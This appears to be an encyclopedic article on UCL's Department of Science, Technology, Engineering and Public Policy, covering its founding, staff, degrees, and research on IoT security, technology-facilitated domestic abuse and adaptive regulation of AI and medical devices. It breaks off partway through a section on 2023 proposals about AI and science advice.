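# UCL STEaPP: a university department for technology policy and its work on AI governance

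## How the department began, who works there and what it teaches

The Department of Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (STEaPP) is part of University College London (UCL). It opened in September 2013 within the university's engineering faculty. Its staff study how governments obtain and use technical knowledge, and how they regulate new technologies such as internet-connected devices and artificial intelligence (AI). They also train people for policy work, mostly through master's degrees. Some staff research AI governance, while others work on energy, climate change, cities and science diplomacy.

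### The founding

According to UCL's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, which the university wrote for a 2021 national research assessment, the faculty had recognised that engineering's effects on society called for sustained contact with policymakers. UCL describes STEaPP as the UK's only science and policy department within an engineering faculty.

Brian Collins and Jason Blackstock, then director and deputy director of UCL's Centre for Engineering Policy, made a fuller case in The Engineer before the department opened. They wrote that practising engineers increasingly had to contribute to decisions with large public consequences, or even make them. They asked when in their education engineers learned how such decisions are made, and what part public institutions should play in engineering research. They planned to teach engineers and policymakers in parallel streams, and to set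 up a cross-faculty institute where officials would work with UCL's researchers from the first idea for a project to its implementation. Their topics included energy, infrastructure and digital technology. The common theme was how technical expertise enters public decisions, which is close to what specialists call science advice, the supply of scientific and technical knowledge to people who decide on public matters.

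Research Professional News reported a more immediate cause. Researchers at SPRU, the University of Sussex's science and technology policy research unit, had offered to move to UCL as a group. After months of negotiation, UCL decided to build its own department instead of taking on the unit and its core faculty of around 30. The outlet named no source for this account. Anthony Finkelstein, UCL's dean of engineering, said only that there were "many excellent people at Sussex", that UCL might approach individuals across the country, and that it would also advertise openly.

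Finkelstein planned to hire up to 20 academics at all levels, with significant recruitment in the first two years and further hires in each of the next five. He expected a budget of about £5 million a year. The new department would absorb the Centre for Engineering Policy, whose director, Collins, had been chief scientific adviser to the government's transport and business departments. UCL's older Department of Science and Technology Studies would stay separate. Finkelstein also wanted a course for working policy professionals, including civil servants.

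The timing invited suspicion because STEaPP was due to open a month before the census date for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic assessment of research at UK universities. For each subject, universities submit publications, a description of their research environment and case studies of their influence outside academia. The results help to determine how much public research funding each university receives. Research Professional News pointed out that UCL could take credit for the past work of any leading researcher it hired before the census. Finkelstein replied that it was "not just about the REF". He said that some staff would arrive too late to count and that a new department would struggle to produce case studies, which are based on past work and at the time carried 20 per cent of the marks. He preferred to talk about UCL's breadth in science and engineering and its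 location in central London, close to the government, the civil service and the courts.

Later events give him some support. In the subject area where STEaPP later appeared, UCL's aims for the 2014 exercise concerned only another department, Security and Crime Science, though UCL may have entered individual STEaPP staff under other subjects.

### Growth and size

Blackstock became the first head. According to XPRIZE's *Jason Blackstock*, he had trained as a physicist and worked in a quantum research group at Hewlett Packard's laboratories before turning to the international governance of climate and energy. By December 2013 the department had recruited McCarthy to set up a professional master's course, according to *Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy* (McCarthy, 2013).

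Doctoral training followed in 2015, with a conventional PhD and a Doctor of Public Administration. People can study for the Doctor of Public Administration full-time or part-time while staying in their jobs, and UCL presents it as unique to the university. Students on both routes take eight taught modules, which include training on what policy is, how the policy process works and how to shape research so that policymakers can use it.

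Joanna Chataway took over as head in late 2018. She had been deputy director of SPRU, the Sussex unit at the centre of the founding story, though nothing links her to the reported bid. She and Madeline Carr, one of the department's cyber security specialists, wrote in Research Professional News that the department was in a difficult position because policy work opens opportunities for academics but also challenges the way they work.

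In 2019 STEaPP moved to a larger building, Shropshire House. The Security and Crime Science department moved its research staff and all its PhD students there too. That year the two departments and UCL Computer Science launched a £5.4 million doctoral centre in cybersecurity, paid for by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funder. Students at the centre work in groups to review research on topics proposed by outside bodies such as the Home Office.

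This closeness makes STEaPP hard to measure on its own, because the two departments entered REF 2021 together, under social work and social policy. UCL gives the number of staff submitted as 42 full-time equivalents in one passage and 44 in another. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time post, or several part-time posts that add up to one.) Security and Crime Science accounted for 24, which leaves STEaPP with 18 or 20, close to the ceiling Finkelstein set in 2013. The document's more striking claims of growth cover both departments. For example, the rise from 11 staff in 2014 starts from a figure for Security and Crime Science before STEaPP joined it.

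| Measure, from UCL's REF 2021 statement | STEaPP | Both departments |
|---|---|---|
| Staff submitted (full-time equivalent) | 18 or 20, by subtraction | 42 or 44 |
| Doctoral students | 39 PhD and 5 Doctor of Public Administration since 2015 | 68 PhD students registered at the time |
| Doctorates completed | 4 | 63 PhDs since the previous REF |
| Promotions to professor since 2014 | 2 | 4 |
| Research centres and institutes led | 2 | 6 |
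| Spending from research grants | no separate figure | over £15.6 million |

The two centres in STEaPP's column both concern digital security. PETRAS is a group of universities that studies the security of the Internet of Things, everyday objects that connect to the internet. The Research Institute for Sociotechnical Cyber Security (RISCS) studies how people and organisations affect security. During the same period, the two departments made emerging technology a shared research priority and appointed seven academics to it. Four of them worked in STEaPP: Jeremy Watson (who arrived in 2014), Carr and Irina Brass (2017), and Leonie Tanczer (2018). The department's interest in regulating technology grew largely with these appointments.

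### Staff and their years in the department

Brass works on the regulation of emerging technologies, especially technical standards, the agreed specifications that manufacturers follow, usually by choice. She has chaired a committee on the Internet of Things at BSI, the UK's national standards body. EUI's profile *Irina Brass*, online in late 2024, lists her as an associate professor in STEaPP and the leader of a project on connected, intelligent medical devices.

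Roser Pujadas, a lecturer in digital innovation, studies how digital platforms govern their users and how governments might govern the platforms. She has recently researched AI that reaches people through such platforms, according to LSE's *Dr Roser Pujadas*, online in July 2025. She probably joined after the 2021 submission, since UCL did not name her in it among the recruits to emerging technology.

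Watson led PETRAS from STEaPP and was president of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a professional body, in 2016–17. The Centre for Science and Policy's *University College London* lists him as a UCL professor, but the list is undated, so his present position is uncertain.

Two of the department's best-known staff have moved to UCL Computer Science. Carr, who studies the international politics of cyber security, led RISCS while at STEaPP. The Org's *Madeline Carr* lists her STEaPP post as lasting only from 2017 to 2018, but the end date probably marks her promotion to professor rather than her departure, because UCL still counted her among the two departments' staff in the 2021 submission. The World Economic Forum's *Madeline Carr* now lists her in Computer Science, where she also directs a Technology Policy Lab.

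Tanczer studies technology, security and gender, and especially technology-facilitated abuse, which is the use of phones, accounts or connected devices to monitor, control or harass someone, often a partner. She was a postdoctoral researcher on PETRAS before her lectureship at STEaPP. *Tech-enabled violence against women and girls is a global emergency* (2026), the Mayor of London's press release for a conference she organised, shows that she too was in Computer Science by May 2026. Her early studies of connected devices and domestic abuse are STEaPP research, but work she began after leaving belongs to Computer Science, even where it continues the same line of research.

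The remaining three specialise in how governments use knowledge. Chataway studies science and innovation policy and has long worked on health and lower-income countries. Before Sussex and STEaPP, she worked at the Open University and the research institute RAND Europe. SASE's undated *Joanna Chataway* describes her as head of department. More recent recruitment material calls her Professor of Science and Technology Policy and doesn't mention the headship, so she may no longer hold the post.

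Chris Tyler headed the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which briefs MPs and peers on research, before taking up a new post as STEaPP's deputy head, according to Research Professional News' *Parliamentary science adviser leaves Westminster for UCL* (2017). UCL's REF statement dates his appointment to 2019, perhaps because his contract changed. He studies how legislatures and governments can build the use of evidence into their routines. World Science Forum's *Dr Chris Tyler*, online in October 2025, lists him as an associate professor in the department.

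Geoff Mulgan joined in February 2020 as professor of collective intelligence, public policy and social innovation. Collective intelligence is the study of how groups think and decide together, often with the help of computers. He had directed the UK government's Strategy Unit and then spent most of the 2010s as chief executive of Nesta, an innovation foundation. The OECD's *Geoff Mulgan* page still listed him as a STEaPP professor in August 2026. Apart from Mulgan, Chataway and Carr, only one person hired across both departments in the REF period was not an early-career researcher.

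### Degrees and client projects

STEaPP's main degree is the Master of Public Administration (MPA), a professional qualification for people who work in government or deal with it. The department offers five versions. Students on all five learn how governments shape policies, how officials collect and manage evidence, and how decisions are made, according to Study International's *Develop solutions for global crises at University College London*, a promotional page.

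The MPA closest to AI governance is the one in Digital Technologies and Policy. It takes one year full-time at UCL's Bloomsbury campus, and Whatuni lists it for entry in September 2027. Its approach is "socio-technical", meaning that students examine a technology together with the people and organisations around it. According to Prospects' *Digital Technologies and Policy MPA*, applicants need at least an upper second-class degree in a relevant subject, and work experience helps but is optional.

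A good part of the MPA is practical work. Students either join a group that works on a policy problem for an outside client or carry out an individual project with their existing employer. The project lasts nine months, according to Think Postgrad's description of the course for 2024 entry. Students collect and analyse data, manage the project and present results to a client, which is much closer to a junior policy job than writing a dissertation would be. Past partners include BSI, the Royal Academy of Engineering, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, Save the Children and the World Health Organization. These projects also give the department regular contact with bodies that write rules and standards.

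Two further degrees open the department to a wider range of students. One is the BSc in Science and Engineering for Social Change, a three-year, full-time course at UCL East, the university's campus in Stratford. It goes well beyond what Collins and Blackstock proposed in 2013, which was undergraduate courses to give engineers from other disciplines an early introduction to policy. One BSc student worked with residents and Waltham Forest Council, a local authority in north-east London, on redesigning library services.

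The other is an online MSc with the same name as the department. It suits people who cannot leave their jobs or move to London, so it is close to the course for civil servants that Finkelstein wanted. Students can finish in twelve months or spread their modules over up to five years. The syllabus covers diplomacy, the regulation of fast-changing technologies and the communication of technical evidence. TopUniversities' *Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy MSc* lists a fee of £22,900 a year and an application deadline of August 2027. The Doctor of Public Administration was still open to applicants in 2026, according to UCAS's *Science, Technology, Engineering and Public Policy (Research)*.

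It is harder to tell how well the teaching works. The graduates quoted by Study International are enthusiastic, and one, a digital rights activist from Paraguay, went on from the MPA to a PhD in the department, but UCL had good reason to choose satisfied students for a recruitment page. Discover Uni, the official comparison site, offers little help with the BSc so far, because the student data on its page *BSc (Hons) Science and Engineering for Social Change* comes from people on other engineering courses.

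## Studies carried out with government, standards bodies and support services

Much of STEaPP's research on digital security resembles the client projects on its master's course. The researchers find an organisation with a problem, such as a standards body or a women's refuge, and work on the problem with the people there. UCL calls the methods action research and embedded research. In action research, the people who face a problem help design and carry out the study, which aims to change what they do as well as describe it. In embedded research, the researcher joins the organisation they are studying, for example as a committee member.

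Both methods give researchers access to people who might ignore a questionnaire from a stranger. But the groups are small and aren't random samples, so these studies can show how a problem arises or what a service fails to notice, but not how common the problem is. Researchers who have spent months helping a partner may also judge the results favourably.

The main account of the three projects below, *Digital technologies for societal security*, needs similar caution. UCL wrote it as a case study for REF 2021, so the university had good reason to present the work well.

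### PETRAS, RISCS and the policy lab

PETRAS, whose name stands for privacy, ethics, trust, reliability, acceptability and security, paid for much of this research. It started in 2016 as a three-year hub within a government programme on the Internet of Things. Nine universities, led by UCL, took part with more than 47 companies and public bodies, according to ITPro's *Government launches new IoT research hub*. The number of universities soon rose to 11. Devex's *The PETRAS Internet of Things Research Hub*, a directory entry, puts the public grant at £9.7 million and the total with partners' contributions at about £23 million.

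Funding for the government programme ended in 2018–19, but PETRAS continued as a national centre of excellence. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, invested £13.85 million in it for January 2019 to September 2023, according to UKRI's *Area of investment and support*. This second phase was planned to focus on how security changes when AI runs on devices and local networks instead of in centralised systems, according to Imperial College London's *UK launches National Centre of Excellence for IoT Systems Cybersecurity* (2019). The centre also held open competitions for research funding, which probably explains how it grew from 12 universities at the launch to 16 institutions, including the art museum group Tate, in UCL's 2021 submission. PETRAS (2024) later counted 22 universities and UKRI 23.

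Jeremy Watson directed both phases and had helped develop the programme that funded the second. STEaPP staff worked mainly on standards, governance and policy, a strand that Madeline Carr co-led in the first phase. Watson still held the title of director in February 2024. By March 2025, UKRI had listed all its money for the programme as distributed, so PETRAS has probably stopped funding new research.

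RISCS, which is older than STEaPP, opened at UCL in October 2012 as the Research Institute in the Science of Cyber Security, under Angela Sasse of UCL Computer Science. GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, established it with the research councils and the business department, and it had a grant of £3.8 million. According to Imperial College London's *The Research Institute in the Science of Cyber Security*, teams from seven universities worked on how an organisation can tell how secure it is and how people can make better security decisions.

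Carr directed RISCS from 2018 to 2022, according to RISCS's *About Us*. During that period, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, funded the institute. UCL reported that RISCS co-funded about £500,000 of research projects a year. Tristan Caulfield briefly succeeded Carr, and in January 2023 the institute moved to the University of Bristol. Its director there is Genevieve Liveley, a classicist who studies the stories people tell about technology. The institute published an annual report for 2024/25 and was still advertising events in 2025, according to RISCS's *News*.

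Much less is public about the Digital Technologies Policy Lab. It aims to help policymakers keep up with how quickly society adopts digital technology. Carr directed it from STEaPP in 2021 and probably took it with her to Computer Science. It is unclear whether the lab was still active in 2026.

### Small firms and technical standards

Small firms often adopt technical standards but have seldom had much part in writing them, so a standard for connected products may suit the larger companies whose staff sit on the committees. Irina Brass studied this problem from within BSI. She joined its Internet of Things committee because of her PETRAS research, and it elected her chair in 2017.

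In July 2018 Brass organised a workshop at BSI. Five small firms from the consumer market and a trade association for small and medium-sized makers of domestic appliances discussed standards with retailers, consumer groups, people who write standards and officials from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Three of the firms helped to produce a guide, *Navigating and Informing the IoT Standards Landscape*, which BSI published in 2019. Brass and her co-authors drew on the workshop discussions, PETRAS research and advice from the committee, and included a section on what the firms wanted from future standards.

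A group of STEaPP's MPA students took the research further by sitting in on several standards committees and by interviewing and surveying several small firms. Using both methods made sense, because firms that never attend a committee cannot describe what happens there, and long-standing members may no longer notice what puts newcomers off. BSI published the students' report as well. Its head of industry and government said that BSI found small firms hard to reach, and that having outsiders do the work helped "because it made the results more objective". The students were not fully independent, though, since BSI was their client and a member of their own department chaired one of its committees.

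University College London describes the guide as the first to acknowledge and address the shortage of small firms in this area of standards work. Five firms are enough to identify some of the obstacles but not to represent the whole industry, and firms willing to attend a workshop at BSI are probably more interested in standards than most. UCL gives no figure for how many small firms joined a committee afterwards, so it is hard to tell whether the guide changed who writes the standards.

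In a larger study, Shane Johnson's team in the neighbouring Security and Crime Science department examined the material that manufacturers supplied with 270 connected devices. None of it stated how long the manufacturer would provide security updates, and only 5 per cent explained how the manufacturer would protect data stored in the cloud. The study covers far more products than Brass's workshop could, but finding out why firms leave this information out would require talking to them.

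### How officials judge cybersecurity evidence

Carr and Alex Chung studied the civil servants who advise on how the country should respond to cyber threats, whereas research on the human side of cyber security usually concerns people who use computers at home or at work. An official may have to compare a government briefing, an academic paper and a security company's report. These sources can contradict one another, and some of their authors have an interest in the conclusion. The official may also have little time and no technical training.

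Carr and Chung worked with Siraj Shaikh's group at Coventry University, in collaboration with the NCSC. The project ran from October 2017 to May 2019, according to Coventry University's *Evaluating Cyber Security Evidence for Policy Advice*. Coventry University puts the grant from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council at £500,000.

The team interviewed 15 people and surveyed 69 online. Carr, Shaikh and colleagues (2019), in *Policy challenges in UK cybersecurity*, reported where these people went for technical advice:

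| Source of technical advice | Share who used it |
|---|---|
| Their own department | 71% |
| The NCSC | 70% |
| People outside government | 65% |
| Other government departments | 57% |
| Websites and blogs | 55% |
| Law enforcement | 39% |

The heavy use of websites and blogs suggests that official channels did not meet every need. Participants also asked for a weekly summary of media coverage, a common vocabulary and a central body to hold the essential sources. Apparently, 42 per cent of them thought the civil service's practice of moving staff between posts harmed cybersecurity policymaking, while 33 per cent thought it helped.

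These percentages describe 69 people and cannot represent the civil service as a whole. Carr and colleagues called the participants government policy specialists, but only 44 per cent said they worked for the government. The interviews and free comments are more useful than the exact percentages because they show what difficulties officials face. Responsibility for cybersecurity is spread across many departments, so an official may not know who has the relevant information. Officials are also unsure what counts as good evidence.

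Carr and Chung made an interactive map of UK cyber policy to help officials find information. RISCS funded the five-month project, and DCMS and the NCSC helped make the map. It contains 2,400 data points and 2,000 links to web pages, and shows which parts of government work on cybersecurity. In February 2019, staff from five departments, including the Cabinet Office and HM Revenue and Customs, attended a workshop to check it. RISCS put the map on its website on 1 May.

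Of 57 people who answered a question about such a map, 79 per cent said that access to one would be useful, and another 14 per cent said that it might be. These answers show demand for a map, but not how often officials used the one they got or whether it improved their advice. The map would need regular updating, because departments reorganise and web pages move.

Dawda, Carr and colleagues addressed the problem of conflicting evidence in a separate paper, *An Evidence Quality Assessment Model for Cyber Security Policymaking* (2018). They proposed a way to compare sources on several attributes of quality, so that officials could weigh the findings systematically, and demonstrated the model on a sample of sources. A fair test would compare the advice of officials who used the model with the advice of officials who did not.

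### Technology-facilitated abuse in the home

Leonie Tanczer worked with the charity Privacy International and the London Violence Against Women and Girls Consortium on her Gender and IoT project while she was at STEaPP. Together they produced guides, infographics and lists of resources on connected devices. According to University College London, the research involved all 29 women's shelters and refuges in London. STEaPP also held a digital security training event for support workers in 2018.

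The researchers found that support services struggled to advise victims about connected devices. The services' risk assessments and safety plans did not explicitly cover abuse through these devices, so a support worker could follow the normal procedure and never ask who controlled the heating or the cameras in a victim's home. Every refuge in London took part in the project, so this gap is unlikely to be one organisation's oversight. Because refuges only meet people who have sought help, the project could not establish how many people suffer this kind of abuse.

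Ordinary security measures miss abuse carried out through connected devices because the abuser is often the person who buys the devices, sets them up and holds the account. Datta Burton, Tanczer and colleagues (2021) pointed this out in *The UK Code of Practice for Consumer IoT Security*, a report that DCMS commissioned.

Suppose a man installs a smart speaker, a heating control and an indoor camera in the home he shares with his partner, and registers them under his own account. She uses them every day but has no permission to change their settings and may not know what they are. He can watch her through the camera while he is out. He can turn the heating up and down from his phone and, when she mentions it, tell her she is imagining things. He can increase her bills by running the heating when electricity is most expensive. He can also frighten her by falsely claiming that a device records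 everything she says.

None of this takes hacking skill, because the man only uses features that the manufacturer put in the app. Datta Burton and colleagues call such a person a "UI-bound" abuser, a term from earlier research. UI stands for user interface, the ordinary buttons and menus on a screen.

Most security advice assumes that the attacker is a stranger. The government's 2018 Code of Practice for connected products, for example, covers areas such as default passwords and software updates. These measures can keep a burglar or a distant hacker out of the system, but they don't stop the man in the example, who knows the password and whom the system recognises as its rightful user. A stronger password might even make things worse for his partner, because it would keep her out of his account.

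The problem may continue after the couple separate. The woman may keep a device without realising that her former partner still has access to it, because many products do not show clearly who is connected. But a camera that he once used against her may help to protect her when she lives alone and controls the account, so removing the camera or the remote controls from the product would be too simple a solution. Telling victims to stop using their devices has the further disadvantage of making them responsible for avoiding the abuse.

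Datta Burton and colleagues suggested several design changes to these products. A device could allow more than one account holder, with rights that everyone in the household can see. It could show in one place who has access, regularly ask people whether they still agree to share access, and keep a record of past commands. Manufacturers could also test products for this kind of misuse before selling them, as they already do for technical weaknesses. These ideas are sensible, but each would need testing with people at different stages of an abusive relationship. For instance, a woman could use the record of commands to see what her partner had done, but he could also use it to check on her for as long as he controlled the account.

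The project produced far better evidence about how this abuse works than about how often it happens. In 2021 there were no figures for abuse through connected devices. Few support services recorded abuse through technology separately, and those that did rarely distinguished smart speakers from phones.

Tanczer's team ran an online survey asking people who work with victims in the UK whether connected devices had been a concern in this work. Of the 53 people who answered, 33 (62 per cent) said yes, 9 said no and 11 did not know. Another 58 left the question blank. The 62 per cent figure does not measure the share of victims affected, because a worker who had met one case and a worker who had met fifty would both have answered yes. Written comments showed that some respondents had confused connected devices with ordinary phones and computers.

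Larger studies do not answer the question, because they covered technology in general and their figures describe people who had already suffered domestic abuse. The charity Refuge reported that 72 per cent of the people who used its services in 2019 had experienced abuse through technology. In a US study of 1,137 people, the figure among victims of domestic abuse was between 60 and 63 per cent.

For the same reason, UCL went too far when it wrote that the Gender and IoT research had shown technology-enabled domestic abuse to be "on the rise". It may well be rising as more homes acquire connected devices, but researchers would need comparable counts from different years to show it. So far they have relied mostly on interviews and focus groups, where they can at least explain what a connected device is before asking about it.

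## Analysis of how to regulate AI and other new technologies

In another part of STEaPP's research, staff compare laws, technical standards, company documents and past cases, sometimes with a few interviews, and use this evidence to argue for how governments should make rules. This research relies less on working inside organisations, and it includes most of the department's work on AI.

Much of this analysis starts from the pacing problem, which is that a technology can change faster than the law. One response is adaptive governance, in which regulators plan from the start to revise a rule as evidence about the technology's risks comes in.

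### Rules that regulators plan to revise

*Regulating IoT*, a 2017 paper by Brass, Tanczer and colleagues, explained that manufacturers of connected devices have little reason to add security features, which cost money and shorten battery life. In 2016 attackers took over devices that had easily guessed factory passwords and used them to interrupt the services of two internet companies, OVH and Dyn. The EU and the US had mostly responded with voluntary principles such as "security by design". These referred firms to a large and growing collection of standards, which different industries were writing separately.

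Brass and colleagues doubted that top-down rules would be enough. They also wanted governments to train small firms, make it easier for companies to share information about threats, and reward those that joined security schemes. Brass and Jesse Sowell wrote at greater length about adaptive governance of the Internet of Things in a 2020 article in the journal Regulation & Governance.

The idea predates both articles. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for American regulators who already worked this way. Arthur Petersen later joined STEaPP. In January 2016 the department hosted a conference on the subject with the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss foundation.

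McCray and colleagues set two conditions for planned adaptation. A regulator must commit in advance to reassessing the rule, and it must organise the collection of new evidence for that reassessment. Both conditions must be met, and the evidence must reach the people who write the rule.

Their best example is American air quality regulation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for six common pollutants, and the law requires a new scientific review of each limit every five years. EPA researchers first summarise what is known about a pollutant's effects on health, and a committee of outside scientists then checks the summary. The agency's policy officials consider whether to recommend a different limit only after that check. This order is meant to protect the scientific assessment from policy pressures over the choice of limit.

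Congress also funded extra research on particulates, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust, to inform the coming reviews. The EPA had started by regulating visible smoke. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it moved to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5.

Such programmes are rare. McCray and colleagues collected 32 American initiatives for revising rules, and only five met both conditions. Six of the others were promises of regular reviews, but the researchers could not confirm that any review had taken place. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result. The search was informal, so it may have missed some programmes. The five that qualified covered air quality, aircraft, medicines and nutrition, which all change much more slowly than software.

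IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the report of the conference at STEaPP, gives an example of what can happen when no review of a rule is planned. When engineers did not fully understand how cast metal parts behaved, regulators required manufacturers to use extra metal. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. One remedy is a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a fixed date unless it is renewed. Another is to approve a product in stages. The European Medicines Agency had begun to try this by licensing a medicine first for the patients who needed it most and widening the licence as data came in.

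The usual objection is that firms need to know the rules before they invest. Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the conference that companies also fear revisions will only make rules stricter. Regulators may resist too, because they fought hard for the existing rule or do not want to look arbitrary. IRGC replies in its report that change will come anyway, and that a scheduled review is easier to plan for than a sudden overhaul after a disaster. This only partly answers the objection, because firms still can't predict the result of the review.

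Reviews also take staff and time. The EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline that Congress had set in law, and began several reviews only after opponents sued. A smaller regulator overseeing a faster-changing technology would probably do worse.

Researchers outside STEaPP have since applied the approach to AI systems that produce text and images. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) lists weak oversight, regulatory uncertainty and regulatory capture among the approach's risks. Regulatory capture means that the industry gains too much influence over its regulator, and it is a particular danger here because a regulator that revises its rules often will need information from the companies each time.

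### Medical devices whose software changes

Brass brought this line of research to AI through REG-MEDTECH, a project on connected, intelligent medical devices that ran from October 2021 to March 2023. Such devices may be physical products that contain AI, or they may consist only of software. PETRAS funded the project, and Brass worked on it with Andrew Mkwashi, a research fellow. Their partners were BSI and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. According to EUI, Brass also led a project on adaptive regulation of advanced biological medicines.

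A hypothetical case shows why these devices are difficult to regulate. A hospital buys software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. The manufacturer has tested one version and received approval for it. Months later, the manufacturer retrains the software on new scans, mostly from younger patients. The software's average accuracy improves, but it misses more strokes in older people. The approval was based on test results that no longer describe the product.

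The same update connects the software to the hospital's old image archive, which no longer receives security fixes. An attacker who gets into the archive could block or alter the scans, and a doctor could then miss a stroke even though the software worked as designed.

Several bodies are involved in this case. The MHRA is responsible for judging whether the device is acceptably safe. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law on patients' data. The National Cyber Security Centre advises on attacks but does not approve medical devices. The hospital runs the archive. They could all do their jobs properly without anyone checking the connection between the two systems. If a patient is harmed, it may also be unclear whether the manufacturer, the software developer, the hospital or the doctor is liable.

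Under an adaptive rule, the manufacturer and the regulator could settle part of this before the sale by agreeing which changes need a new approval, what results the hospital must report for different groups of patients, and how large a fall in accuracy would trigger a review. The archive is harder to regulate because no single regulator can write a rule for the whole system.

Brass and Mkwashi found these problems in medical device regulation. UCL's *The future of medical device regulation and standards* (2022), a press release on their white paper, lists uncertain liability, weak points where new devices meet older hospital systems, and the difficulty of assigning a risk class to a device whose behaviour may change. The risk class determines how closely a device is examined before sale. The release also reports that standards and guidance mostly lacked controls on the quality of the data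 behind these devices.

The project's main conclusion was that regulators had begun to write suitable requirements, but organisations lacked the standards and guidelines to meet them. For example, a rule may require a manufacturer to make its AI explainable even though there is no agreed way to show that it is. In addition to the white paper, the researchers therefore produced a free tool that maps existing and planned standards.

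The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. PETRAS's *REG-MEDTECH* (2022) reports 14 interviews and a roundtable in April 2022. The printed total for the roundtable is 45 participants, but the categories add up to 46. Health facilities supplied 16 of the 60 contributions and manufacturers only three, all at the roundtable. UCL quotes one interviewee as a manufacturer, though, so the team may have counted that person under another heading. Patients had no separate category. BSI was also a partner in the project, which found a need for more standards. These limitations don't make the finding wrong, and the MHRA's involvement gave the researchers access to people who knew the rules well.

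The white paper also came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. It mainly covers devices that do one medical task, whereas a hospital can now use a general-purpose model for many different tasks.

### Where the UK rules stand in 2026

The UK has decided to move towards adaptive regulation of medical AI but has not finished writing the rules. Manufacturers already have to monitor their devices after sale, and the government strengthened those duties for Great Britain in June 2025. That September, the MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to consider what else should change.

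The commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. According to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. People who answer such a call are more likely than others to want change, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion in the health service as a whole. In *Regulatory round up April 2026* (2026), the medical technology trade association ABHI told members to expect no immediate new requirements for digital and AI products.

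The commission reported on 10 September 2026. According to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it recommended that new AI models start with a limited authorisation, which it compared to a learner driver's L-plates. The NHS would use a model under close supervision until the model had proved safe in practice, and the regulator could then grant a fuller authorisation. Monitoring would continue as long as the device was in use. The commission also wanted the public to be able to look up safety incidents involving a particular device, and the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers.

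These proposals closely resemble the staged licensing of drugs that speakers discussed at STEaPP in 2016. They would deal with the retrained stroke software better than a single approval. They do less about the old archive, which is not an AI device.

The familiar objections also came up. ABHI's director of regulation welcomed the report but stressed that the approach should be predictable. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI on this scale.

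On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). Acceptance alone does not change what manufacturers must do. On the same day the MHRA invited applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, its scheme for testing how to regulate AI devices. This phase will focus on devices already on the market, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The MHRA is therefore still working out how to do the monitoring the government has agreed to.

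### AI inside advertising systems

Roser Pujadas studies AI that is harder to find than a medical device, which has a manufacturer, a buyer and a regulator. This AI is hard to find because companies have built it into the systems that exchange data and sell advertising behind websites and apps. She calls this process infrastructuralisation, meaning that AI becomes part of the systems that many other services depend on. People then use it without choosing to, and often without knowing it is there.

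In online advertising, for example, a small file called a cookie may identify a person's browser to an advertising company when they open a web page. A tracking pixel, an invisible image on the page, reports the visit. If the person blocks cookies, a company may still recognise the device from details such as its screen size and fonts, a technique called fingerprinting. Companies pass the information on through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one organisation's software request data from another's. AI can then estimate what the person is likely to click, help to set an advertiser's bid and choose which advert to show, all before the page has loaded.

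The process is difficult to regulate because no single company runs all of it. A law on how a social network may use its users' data may not apply to a data broker or an advertising exchange later in the process. Companies may also use AI to get around existing rules. For example, they could generate synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) and argue that privacy law does not cover it.

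UCL's *The infrastructuralisation of AI*, an advertisement for a doctoral student to work with Pujadas, sets out her plans to investigate this. The student would examine how AI in these systems affects the personalisation of social media content, the spread of false news and the polarisation of debate, and would then assess the threat to human rights. The published work behind these plans includes a 2024 study by Pujadas and her co-authors on how data-exchange tools create infrastructure spread across many organisations.

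The proposed "technographic" method is to study a technology by reading public documents about it. Companies publish technical instructions so that other firms' programmers can connect to their systems. The instructions for an advertising exchange, for instance, may list every piece of information that a bidder can receive about a user. Such instructions can reveal more than a privacy policy, because programmers need accurate details to make the connection work.

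Public documents can show that a system is able to pass on a person's location, but not how often it does so or what an AI model does with the information. Companies choose what to publish and can change it without notice. To show that such a system makes political debate more polarised, the student would also need evidence about users, perhaps from an experiment or the companies' data.

### Research on cities

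STEaPP has also studied urban infrastructure and government. Michele Acuto, an urban politics specialist, directed its City Leadership Lab, which worked on how city governments lead and cooperate, before he moved to the University of Melbourne. The department's later urban research continued to involve public authorities and international organisations. UCL mentions Ellie Cosgrave's work on choreography and the design of sustainable cities, and Carla Washbourne's collaboration with the University of Melbourne and UN-Habitat, the United Nations agency for cities, on how different kinds of knowledge enter urban decisions. Washbourne also worked on flood warning systems in Africa. AI was not the main subject of this research.

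### Two proposals from 2023

Two members of the department made proposals about AI and expert advice in the months after ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. Chris Tyler considered how advisers might use AI, and Geoff Mulgan proposed a new institution to advise governments about it.

Tyler, Akerlof and colleagues (2023) considered what language models could do for people who brief politicians on research in *AI tools as science policy advisers?*, a comment in the journal Nature. According to a summary of the comment by CSET, the American research centre where two of the co-authors worked, they identified two tasks, drafting policy briefs and evidence synthesis, which means finding the studies on a question and combining what they show.

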